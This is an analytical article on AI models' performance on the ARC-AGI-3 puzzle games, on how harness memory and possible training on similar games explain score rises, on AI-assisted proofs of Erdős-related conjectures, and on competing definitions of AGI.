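Tufa Labs had also won the interim prize in June, with an entry called The Duck. It ran a 27-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, which is small compared with the leading commercial models. The Duck stores the game as variables in a Python session, where the model can write code, take an action, look at the result and try again. The model can view the board as a picture or as text, or zoom in on one region.

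The Duck deletes its oldest messages, much as the Standard harness does. Tufa Labs found that hand-designed tools made the model play worse, and that the gains came from better models and from letting the model see pictures. According to ARC Prize, the third-placed entry in June also scored highest with all its extra features turned off, although its framework could generate several possible actions and pick the best.

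A later entry relied on much more engineering. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, which is separate from the private one that decided the prize. It ran Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that had walked past the colour tile in ls20 with a key of the wrong colour. The system tests hypotheses with short series of actions and saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful programs in files. These files remain available when the context window fills up, so they serve the same purpose as the Provider Adapter's compaction.

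The system drops parts of the network and stores many of the remaining weights in three bits each to fit a model of 176 billion parameters onto a single graphics card. It has nine hours to play. Frieder found no single component that explained the result and credits a combination of many design, inference and training choices.

These scores aren't comparable with the official ones, because the entries can run code and their designers built them for ARC-AGI-3. But they show that a freely available model can get most of the credit on games from the most closely guarded set if it has a way to record what it has learned and test its ideas.

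### Explaining the rise

Better memory explains most of the difference between Astra's two scores, but it can't explain why the best score with the Standard harness rose from 7.78% in July to 81.2% in November. The later models may be better at reasoning in general, or their makers may have trained them on games like these.

Older models could already do much of this work when the software specified the method. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that requires a model to write each game's rules as a program. They scored 98.98% on the public games with Opus 4.8, switching to Fable 5 for games on which Opus 4.8 scored below 80. Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5% in the official test. TNW reports that a harness from Nvidia similarly let Opus 5 clear every level. Opus 5 and Astra may therefore have improved partly because they write down rules and check them without being instructed to.

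Other tests show little sign of a sudden leap in general ability. Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, according to TNW, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Astra did better on long office projects and made fewer factual errors, but it did worse on some tests of scientific programming and long documents. An eightfold rise on one test while the index stayed flat suggests a fairly specific improvement, although an index that covers many kinds of work could miss a real improvement in exploring unfamiliar games.

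Training on similar games would produce that pattern. Sol's knowledge ends in February 2026, before ARC-AGI-3 came out, while Opus 5's runs to May, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. By then the public games had been available for weeks, so Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on similar ones, but the dates don't show that it did. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. The Decoder suggests that the company could have had people label good and bad moves in similar puzzles, then used reinforcement learning to reward exploration and planning.

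Guanghan Ning's Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, is a better test because Anthropic couldn't have prepared for it in the same way. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, and it improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this consistent with training on data from the genre.

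Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad game could be an isolated lapse. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, though much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Ning expects ARC-AGI-3 to get the most training effort first and broader skill to follow, as happened with programming tests. On this evidence, both explanations are probably right about Opus 5, and training on the genre best explains its unusually large gain on ARC-AGI-3.

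ARC Prize has more direct evidence of such an effect for its older tests. *ARC Prize 2025* warns of "new forms of benchmark contamination", in which test material gets into a model's training data. ARC Prize gives models the puzzles as grids of digits and doesn't say which colour each digit stands for, yet models used the correct colours in their reasoning. Their training data must therefore have included ARC puzzles, although this doesn't show that it included the hidden ones.

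The evidence for ARC-AGI-3 so far is dates and uneven gains, which is weaker than the colour code. ARC-AGI-3 also represents colours as numbers, so the same clue could appear there. The notes that ARC Prize quotes from Astra refer to colours only by number, but there are too few of them to rule anything out.

The semi-private games could also have leaked. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* prohibits companies from keeping the games they receive during testing, and the foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of a leak. That check won't help much with models that score close to 100%, because there is little room for a gap.

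Astra's Standard scores are better evidence against a leak. A model that had memorised the solutions, or even just the rules, would have little to learn during a game and would lose little when the harness deleted its history. Astra lost between 36 and 80 points, so it must have been working out most of the games as it played. It could still have learned how to work games out by practising on similar ones.

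## The Erdős conjecture and GPT-5.6's work in mathematics

In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero contrasted Sol's trouble playing the games with AI's recent work in mathematics. He wrote that refuting an Erdős conjecture was "a piece of cake" for the new models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Paul Erdős was a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems and offered cash prizes for many of them.

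Romero names neither the conjecture nor the model, but the description fits the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026, seven weeks before GPT-5.6 came out. OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* and described the model only as new, general-purpose and built for reasoning. The public had no access to it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Neither source connects the model to GPT-5.6, so there is no good reason to credit Sol with the disproof. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Anthropic reported days after OpenAI's announcement that Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof, apparently of the same conjecture, which may be why Romero mentions both companies.

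Sol did settle an Erdős problem of its own in July. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists Problem 906, a complex analysis question from 1982, as proved with GPT-5.6 Sol. The number comes from the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems. The same list credits Sol with work on several conjectures by other people, sometimes together with a second model. Such a credit doesn't show how much the mathematicians did themselves.

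### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

Erdős found a better way to use the grid. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², a point well inside a large grid has 16 other points at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid so that this distance becomes 1 gives about 8*n* unit distances. Other numbers are sums of two squares in even more ways, but they need larger grids. The best choice gives about *n* to the power 1 + *C*/log log *n*, where *C* is a constant. *C*/log log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

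The model's proof shows that some arrangements do. For some fixed number *δ* greater than zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n*¹⁺ᵟ unit distances. The original proof didn't give a value for *δ*, but the mathematician Will Sawin later showed that it can be 0.014. This exponent is so small that *n*⁰·⁰¹⁴ doesn't reach 2 until *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. But the conjecture was about growth as *n* increases without limit, so any fixed *δ* above zero refutes it.

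The counterexample generalises Erdős's grid, in which each point can be treated as a single number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced these numbers with larger number systems, in which each number has *f* complex coordinates instead of one. The points then form a grid in a space of many dimensions. This grid contains many steps that have length exactly 1 in every coordinate. The proof then keeps only one coordinate of each point, which puts all the points on a plane. Any two points that differ by one of those steps are exactly one unit apart on that plane.

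Suppose there are *n* points, where *n* is at most *A*ᶠ, and each point has an average of at least *B*ᶠ neighbours at unit distance, with *A* and *B* fixed numbers above 1. Then the average number of neighbours is at least *n* to the power log *B* / log *A*, which stays fixed as *f* grows. Keeping *A* and *B* fixed requires an infinite sequence of number systems whose grids don't become too sparse. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to construct such sequences, for reasons unrelated to distances on a plane.

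In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues discuss why people had missed this. Sawin points out that the obvious generalisation, taking more and more points from a single larger number system, gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so someone who tried it would see no reason to go on to still larger systems. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample and considered letting the systems grow, but found the idea "very scary". Timothy Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but it hadn't occurred to him to look for a disproof, because he thought the conjecture was probably true.

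OpenAI had given the model a collection of Erdős problems as a test. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with Codex. Daniel Litt, one of the nine mathematicians, checked the argument at OpenAI's request and soon became convinced it was correct. The nine together published a shorter version with a full proof.

Computers have also checked the disproof. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the user's stated assumptions. The GitHub user plby published a Lean version of the disproof in *Erdos90*. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a second version and compares it with a third, which runs to about 33,000 lines. The second and third versions both assume two results from the earlier literature.

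### The cycle double cover conjecture

OpenAI does credit GPT-5.6 Sol with a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem from the 1970s. It announced the proof around the time of the July launch. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A cycle is a closed loop along the edges that doesn't visit any point twice. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. According to the conjecture, every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice.

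A graph with four points A, B, C and D and an edge between every two of them has six edges and four triangles: ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD. The edge AB belongs to ABC and ABD, and every other edge also belongs to exactly two triangles, so the four triangles are a cycle double cover. The conjecture has to exclude graphs with bridges because no cycle can contain a bridge, since a loop that crossed one could only return by crossing it again.

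If a graph can be drawn on a flat page without its edges crossing, the borders of its regions form the cover. Other graphs have no such regions, and mathematicians had proved the conjecture only for certain kinds of them.

OpenAI's *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture* builds on two known results. First, it is enough to prove the conjecture for graphs in which exactly three edges meet at every point. Second, François Jaeger and Peter Kilpatrick independently proved in the 1970s that each edge of a bridgeless graph can be labeled with three binary digits, never 000, so that the labels of the edges meeting at each point add up to 000. The labels add digit by digit, and 1 + 1 makes 0, so 100 + 010 = 110.

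The new step replaces each label with a pair of codes that add up to it. At every point, each code must occur in either two of the three pairs or none. The edges that share a code then form separate cycles, because a route that reaches a point along one of them can leave along exactly one other. Each edge has two codes, so it belongs to two cycles, which gives the cover.

In the four-point graph, let 000 stand for the triangle BCD, 100 for ACD, 010 for ABD and 110 for ABC:

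| Edge | Label | Pair of codes | Triangles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AB | 100 | 010, 110 | ABD, ABC |
| CD | 100 | 000, 100 | BCD, ACD |
| AC | 010 | 100, 110 | ACD, ABC |
| BD | 010 | 000, 010 | BCD, ABD |
| AD | 110 | 100, 010 | ACD, ABD |
| BC | 110 | 000, 110 | BCD, ABC |

Suitable pairs are easy to find around a single point, but the pair that suits one end of an edge may not suit the other. The proof expresses the requirement that both ends agree as a system of linear equations. Such a system has no solution only if some combination of its equations produces the contradiction 0 = 1. For any combination that could do so, the proof finds the total by counting certain edges at each point. Each of these edges is counted once at each end, and 1 + 1 = 0 in the arithmetic used here, so the total is always 0 and the system has a solution.

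The argument takes about two pages. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that Bloom called it "a very nice proof" that someone could have found in the 1980s. He suspects that a person might have tried the most natural labelling and given up when the linear algebra failed, whereas the AI kept trying small variations.

### What people contributed to the proof

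OpenAI attributes the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, the setting in which several agents work together, and says Sol also wrote it up in Codex. People chose the problem and wrote the instructions, which the company published as *Prompt used for “A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture”*.

The prompt defines the terms and instructs the model to assume that a complete proof exists. The model may use up to 64 agents at a time and must try a wide range of approaches. Most agents should not be told which approach is currently the favourite, so that they don't all pursue the same idea. Other agents must check each candidate proof for specific mistakes, such as a reduction that creates a new bridge. The model may look up standard theorems but not search for a solution, and it must work for at least eight hours before considering giving up. According to The Decoder, it finished in just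 under an hour.

This helps substantially with managing the search, but the prompt doesn't contain the step from labels to pairs. The closest it comes is the phrase "flow formulations" in a long list of possible approaches. Labellings like the one in the proof are flows, and graph theorists had used flows to work on the conjecture for decades.

The instruction to assume a proof exists also gave Sol some information, since it no longer had to choose between looking for a proof and looking for a counterexample. Gowers, writing about the unit distance result, had counted "look for a counterexample" as a useful hint, because most people would have tried to prove that conjecture. The instruction's more practical purpose was probably to stop Sol from giving up on a famous open problem. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old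 math conjecture* that most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the necessary effort.

The Decoder reports that Bloom traced the proof's core ideas back at least to a 1983 paper by Bermond, Jackson and Jaeger, and criticised OpenAI for not citing it. He assumes that this earlier work influenced the model. OpenAI's account of who produced the proof can still be accurate, but the model completed a line of work that people had started.

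The proof is correct. Carmesin confirms this in *The cycle double cover theorem* and lists three independent Lean versions of the proof or its core, one of them by OpenAI. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), OpenAI had added the full theorem to its version by 9 July, the day GPT-5.6 came out. *Beyond the Library* describes another version, which has 5,713 lines and takes three classical theorems as given.

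In *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI*, Oum (2026) rewrites the argument so that advanced undergraduates can follow it, and lists what remains open. The proof sorts the cycles into at most eight groups, one for each code, but mathematicians believe that five are always enough. The method also does not immediately prove another conjecture, that a simple graph with *n* points needs at most *n* − 1 cycles.

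### How often Sol succeeds in mathematics

A famous proof is a poor guide to how a model usually performs, because AI companies announce the conjectures their models solve and rarely list the ones they don't. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom therefore gave five models the same 68 conjectures, all open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof or disproof in Lean.

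GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none of them. GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 also scored zero, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two.

The test was very hard because Bloom had picked the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems still open on his website, after AI had solved many easier ones. A model could also find a correct argument and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. Sol had scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the answers are known, so the zero doesn't mean that it is bad at mathematics. The zero does make the contrast with the games less strange. That contrast compares one of Sol's best results in mathematics, the cycle double cover, with its average of 7.78% over 55 games.

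The conditions also differed. OpenAI let dozens of agents work on the proof and check one another, while in ARC Prize's official run a single model played each game without tools.

### Why Sol could prove theorems but not finish games

Even with those allowances, it may seem surprising that a model that can find a two-page proof that had eluded mathematicians for fifty years did not finish more puzzle games. One possible explanation, from ARC Prize's account of reasoning models, is that they do well in fields where they have a lot of prior knowledge and can check their answers. Both conditions hold in mathematics. The unit distance proof applied existing number theory to a problem in geometry, and the cycle double cover proof rests on theorems from the 1970s. Sol's agents could also test each lemma before relying on it. In the games, prior knowledge helps much less, and a model can go a long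 time without noticing that its theory is wrong.

Sol's other results support the part about checking more than the part about knowledge. Sol did very well on ARC-AGI-2, where the rules are also unfamiliar but worked examples let a solver test a rule before answering. It also did far better in the games with the harness from Zeng and colleagues, which makes a model write the rules as a program and check the program against the game so far, though Sol still had to discover the rules of each game. But the program also serves as a memory, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from checking.

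OpenAI's explanation is memory. In a proof attempt, a model can build on its earlier reasoning as long as it needs to, whereas the official game harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move. Romero had guessed something similar at the launch, when he wrote that getting to 50% was now a matter of "scaffolding", the software around the model, rather than greater intelligence.

The proof also suggests why forgetting does less damage in mathematics. The prompt was designed to keep many of the 64 agents ignorant of one another's work, and it included instructions to return concrete lemmas and equations. An agent can check and use a lemma without knowing how another agent found it. A plan in the middle of a game is much harder to pass on, because it depends on where the pieces are and what the player has already tried.

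A game also differs from the proof in that the player has to gather evidence by acting. The prompt for the proof defined every term and stated exactly what the model had to show, whereas a game comes with no explanation. Sol could think about a move for any length of time, but it had to try a control to learn what it did, and each experiment uses an action and can lower the score. A failed attempt at a proof takes time and money but leaves the problem unchanged, so a model can keep trying with the persistence that Bloom described.

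This explains why a game is harder than a static puzzle with the same rules. It explains Sol's failures less well, because ARC Prize found that Sol usually understood the mechanics but failed at planning. Difficulty gathering evidence better explains the older models' failures.

The later results support the memory explanation most directly. OpenAI changed only how the harness handled the conversation, and the same model did much better. GPT-6 Astra gained even more from better memory, and with it used fewer actions than people on most levels. It still had to gather evidence by acting, so that requirement can't have been a lasting barrier.

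But memory was only part of the problem. Sol still scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester after the change, and Astra scored 62.7% in the harness that had limited Sol's score. Part of that improvement may come from training on similar games, and there is some evidence that Claude Opus 5 was trained this way. If so, ARC Prize was also right about prior knowledge, because the newer models would have had some experience with this kind of game, as Sol had with mathematics.

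## Whether the score was good or bad

In The Algorithmic Bridge, Romero calls Sol's 7.78% scandalously low, because people beat these games without much trouble, and scandalously high, because no other language model had come close. He also thinks the score shows a qualitative change, because Sol could orient itself in an unfamiliar situation.

### The comparison with people

Romero's figure for human players, above 90%, is too high, but his conclusion still holds with the corrected figure. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, 3.6 times Sol's 13.3% with the official harness. Romero's numbers would put the human score at more than eleven times Sol's.

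People and Sol can be compared without the scoring formula by how often they finished a game. People completed every level in 42% of their attempts at the public games. By The Decoder's count of solved games, Sol had completed at most one of the 25, or 4%.

Romero also writes that he can figure everything out "in a few minutes". That is about right for successful attempts, for which *ARC-AGI-3* reports a median of 8.1 minutes. But most attempts failed, and Romero admits that the games are "not exactly intuitive at first". An ordinary person has a fair chance of finishing a game. This is a weaker claim than Romero's, but it is still enough to make Sol's result look poor.

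### Eighteen times a very small number

Romero calls GPT-5.6 "20 times better than its predecessor". Its score is actually 18 times GPT-5.5's and about five times Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5%. He also says GPT-5.5's 0.43% was the highest score on record when it appeared, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 0.50% in March.

GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% over 55 games is less than a quarter of the credit for a single game. If the hidden games typically have seven levels, it could have earned that score by completing six or seven first levels, which are tutorials, at the human pace. Two more first levels would have raised its score to 0.56% and cut the ratio of GPT-5.6's score to its own from 18 to 14, while two fewer would have raised the ratio to 26. ARC Prize scores each model on a single run, so a little luck on easy levels could have changed the ratio that much.

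Large ratios also can't last on a scale that ends at 100%. A perfect score is only thirteen times Sol's, so no later model could repeat an eighteenfold jump, however much it improved. After Sol, progress seems to slow down if one looks at ratios and to speed up if one looks at points:

| Model and score | Earlier model and score | Ratio | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.78% | Claude Opus 4.8, 1.5% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
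| Claude Opus 5, 30.16% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.78% | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | Claude Opus 5, 30.16% | 2.1 | 32.5 |

*Scores with the Standard harness.*

Romero's better evidence that the score was good is how Sol earned it. Sol beat a whole game and must have got past the first level in several others, which luck on tutorials can't explain. But his claim that the score is high compared with "every other general-purpose language model in existence" goes too far, because he notes later in the essay that Anthropic's Fable had not yet taken the test.

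### A change in kind

Romero explains why orientation matters so much to him by imagining a driver on a dark, snowy road in Ontario who sees a large shape ahead, perhaps a fallen tree or a dead moose. The driver has never been to Ontario or driven in so much snow, but still brakes or steers around the shape. Romero considers this fluid intelligence, and he credits Sol with the same ability because ARC Prize found that it starts a new game by getting its bearings. He calls the score "a qualitative milestone" and wonders whether it is close to a "move 37", a reference to the move that astonished professional Go players when the program AlphaGo played it in 2016.

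The Ontario example is easier than the games. The driver already knows what the pedals do and what to avoid, and braking for an obstacle is one of the most practised responses in driving. A new player of ls20 has to work out what the controls do and what counts as success, so if anything the comparison understates Sol's performance.

Even so, "qualitative" is hard to defend. Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed the mirrored movement in ar25 by its fourth step, and GPT-5.4 finished that game in most settings as a coding agent. Sol differed in how often it worked out the core mechanics, which it did "almost always" while other models often failed. ARC Prize used its strongest language for GPT-6 Astra, which it called "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities".

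### Perception, planning and memory

Romero's argument relies heavily on where Sol fails, which he says is at the planning stage and never at perception. He regards perception as a matter of intelligence, and execution at this level of difficulty as more a matter of memory and planning. He compares Sol to people playing a game in which numbers appear on a screen and then vanish. Chimpanzees can beat people at this game, but that doesn't make people less intelligent than chimpanzees. People know how to count but can't hold that many numbers in mind.

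Part of the difficulty is that "perception" is used in two senses. *ARC-AGI-3* uses it to mean reading the frame, and the designers made the games turn-based so that the challenge would lie in reasoning instead. Romero uses it to mean working out how a game operates, which the foundation calls modelling. In his sense of the word, Sol's strength is a large part of intelligence.

But planning is also on the foundation's list of abilities, and later levels depend on it. A model that has learned each mechanic but can't combine them has failed at something central to the test. Romero draws a conclusion about memory from ARC Prize's finding that "Sol's reasoning on top" breaks down, but that finding is about reasoning.

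He turned out to be partly right, since OpenAI nearly tripled Sol's public score by changing only what it could remember. But in his comparison, people who could write the numbers down would get almost all of them right. Sol still did worse than the average tester even with a better memory, so memory was probably not its only problem.

The two abilities are also hard to separate during play. A player may need to plan several moves to find out what a control does, and a failed plan is often the first sign that the player has misunderstood a rule.

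### The two forecasts

Romero wrote that if one extends the line on the chart "the way the AI guys like to do", models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. He was half joking, and the answer depends entirely on the shape of the line. By his account, the score had risen from 0.43% to 7.78% in three months, a factor of 18.1. Sol needed another factor of 12.9 to reach 100%. If scores kept multiplying at the same rate, that would take

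3 × ln 12.9 / ln 18.1 ≈ 2.6 months,

which gives late September 2026. If they rose by the same 7.35 points every three months instead, they would reach 100% in August 2029.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on 2 September, 55 days after Sol's launch and earlier than even the steeper line predicts, but it needed the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, which produced Sol's 7.78%, the best score in early December was 81.2%. Romero's forecast was about the Standard harness, so it has not yet come true, although it has with the adapter.

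The foundation had set a stricter condition for beating the test in *ARC-AGI-3*. A system has to match human efficiency, on average, across all the private games the first time it sees them. Commercial models play only the 55 semi-private games, which are half of that set.

The second forecast was that a score of 50% would take better scaffolding, not "higher smarts". With OpenAI's general memory settings, Sol scored below 50% even on the easier public games. Zeng and colleagues' harness reached 95.35% on the public games, but it prescribes a method, so some of the intelligence came from its designers.

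A stronger model was also enough to pass 50%. Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, in the same kind of plain harness that Sol had used. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the software with Astra's near-perfect result, which is fair for the last 37 points. Romero was right that scaffolding could get Sol past 50% on some of the games, but wrong to rule out a stronger model as the way there. It is less certain that Astra is also more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because practice on similar games could have raised its score.

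### Other readings of the score

The result drew little attention on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The blog post *GPT-5.6’s Benchmarks Are Great* reports at most a handful of mentions of the benchmark chart in the 940 comments on the launch there. The post mistakenly calls Sol the first frontier model to clear a level of ARC-AGI-3, when Sol was the first to clear a whole game. Customers in July had little reason to care about puzzle games, and a result can matter even if few people discuss it.

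OpenAI investigated, and in its July post it admits that Sol "didn't appear too bright" in the recordings but blames the harness for much of this. It recommends comparing models using the settings it uses in its own products. That advice serves OpenAI's interests, but its position and Chollet's were fairly close after his reply in The Decoder.

ARC Prize's interpretation is the least flattering. *ARC-AGI-3*, written before Sol came out, argues that a model's ability to reason is tied to its knowledge of a field, while a person's is not. It therefore rejects the popular description of AI as "jagged intelligence", brilliant at one task and hopeless at the next. It attributes this unevenness entirely to models learning particular kinds of reasoning in training. This account predicts that a model can prove a famous conjecture and then fail at puzzle games.

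The contrast with people is too sharp, since people also reason better about familiar things. Astra's success in September is stronger evidence against the account, unless OpenAI had trained the model on similar games.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, accepts Astra's success in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He welcomes its use of symbolic models of the games, having argued for such methods for nearly a decade. But for him, the key question is how robust that ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

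### What would count as AGI

Romero holds that "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated", and that we may have to wait for AGI even then.

By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 98.5% on the first test, 95.8% on the second and 100% on the third, according to ARC Prize. Romero's condition now rests mostly on tests that don't exist yet. He anticipated this, and asks how many more versions ARC Prize can create and whether anyone can speak of AGI while it is still possible to design a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. The condition still means something, because the designers might one day fail to find such a test. But ARC Prize is considering basing its next generation of tests on open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Few people can do either on demand, so a model could fail a test of them and still match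 ordinary human ability.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A set of 135 games covers very little of "any skill", and the foundation said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet had said much the same in 2024, when o3 did well on the first test. One reason, given in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that a static puzzle is a very specific kind of problem, in which the solver looks for the simplest rule that fits the examples and only one answer is correct. The games are less narrow because a player can win in many ways, but their rules and goals are still fixed.

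"As efficiently" also depends on what is measured. The foundation considered data, time, computing power and risk, and made what it calls an "opinionated decision" to use the number of actions as a proxy for all of them. Astra took about half as many actions per level as the human baseline, but its 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, compared with $12.78 for a human tester before bonuses. ARC Prize also calculated that the electricity a tester's brain uses would cost 0.067 cents per game. Astra cost about half a million times as much, though API prices cover much more than electricity.

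AI companies tend to define AGI by economic results. OpenAI's charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Romero mentions looser definitions, such as doing 80% of an average office worker's job or earning $200 billion in revenue, and objects that any construction crane can do economically relevant work. That objection applies to a revenue target, which a company could reach with a narrow product, but not to the charter's definition, since a crane does one job and needs an operator.

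A model can meet an economic definition of AGI but not ARC Prize's, or the reverse. In July, Sol was near the top on professional work and far below people on the games. In September, Astra got almost full marks on the games, but OpenAI reported no result for it on GDPval, a test of professional work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) therefore leaves open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own standard. OpenAI's leaders have used the term anyway. Romero reports that Altman had already declared AGI achieved, and Marcus challenges similar claims about Astra by Greg Brockman, the company's president.

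### Refuting a claim and preparing for a test

A reader of Romero's essay in The Algorithmic Bridge objected that ARC-AGI can only refute the claim that a model has human-level intelligence. The reader was invoking the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that observations can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. The reader argued that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because companies reach such scores by building large collections of similar games, and intelligence means coping with what is completely new.

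The argument that Sol lacks human-level intelligence is that a model with it would play about as well as people do, and Sol played much worse. This holds only if the test gave Sol a fair chance to use its abilities, which OpenAI's rerun put in doubt. The argument also needs results from many games, because people can fail a single game too. Three of the ten people who tried ka59 never finished the first level.

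A perfect score can be evidence of general intelligence. Popper thought that a theory gains support, which he called corroboration, by surviving a test it could easily have failed. How much support a perfect score provides depends on what else could have produced it, and practice on similar games can remove nearly all of its value as evidence. To take invented figures, suppose a generally intelligent model would get a perfect score 95% of the time, and a narrower model that had practised on similar games would do so 90% of the time. A perfect score would then favour general intelligence by only 95 to 90. If the narrower model hadn't practised and would succeed only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 95 to 1.

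Models can generate practice games themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model creates and solves new tasks, a program checks the answers, and developers train the model on the reasoning that worked. This loop can produce millions of tasks. The foundation wants to report ARC-AGI-3 scores only for systems that haven't been prepared this way, but it accesses commercial models through an API, so it can't see how they were trained.

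The scoring formula doesn't account for preparation, because it counts actions only from the first frame. A person who has never seen a similar game gets the same score as a model that has practised on a million of them, if both take the same number of actions. If intelligence is how efficiently one acquires new skills, as Chollet argues, the person has shown far more intelligence than the model.
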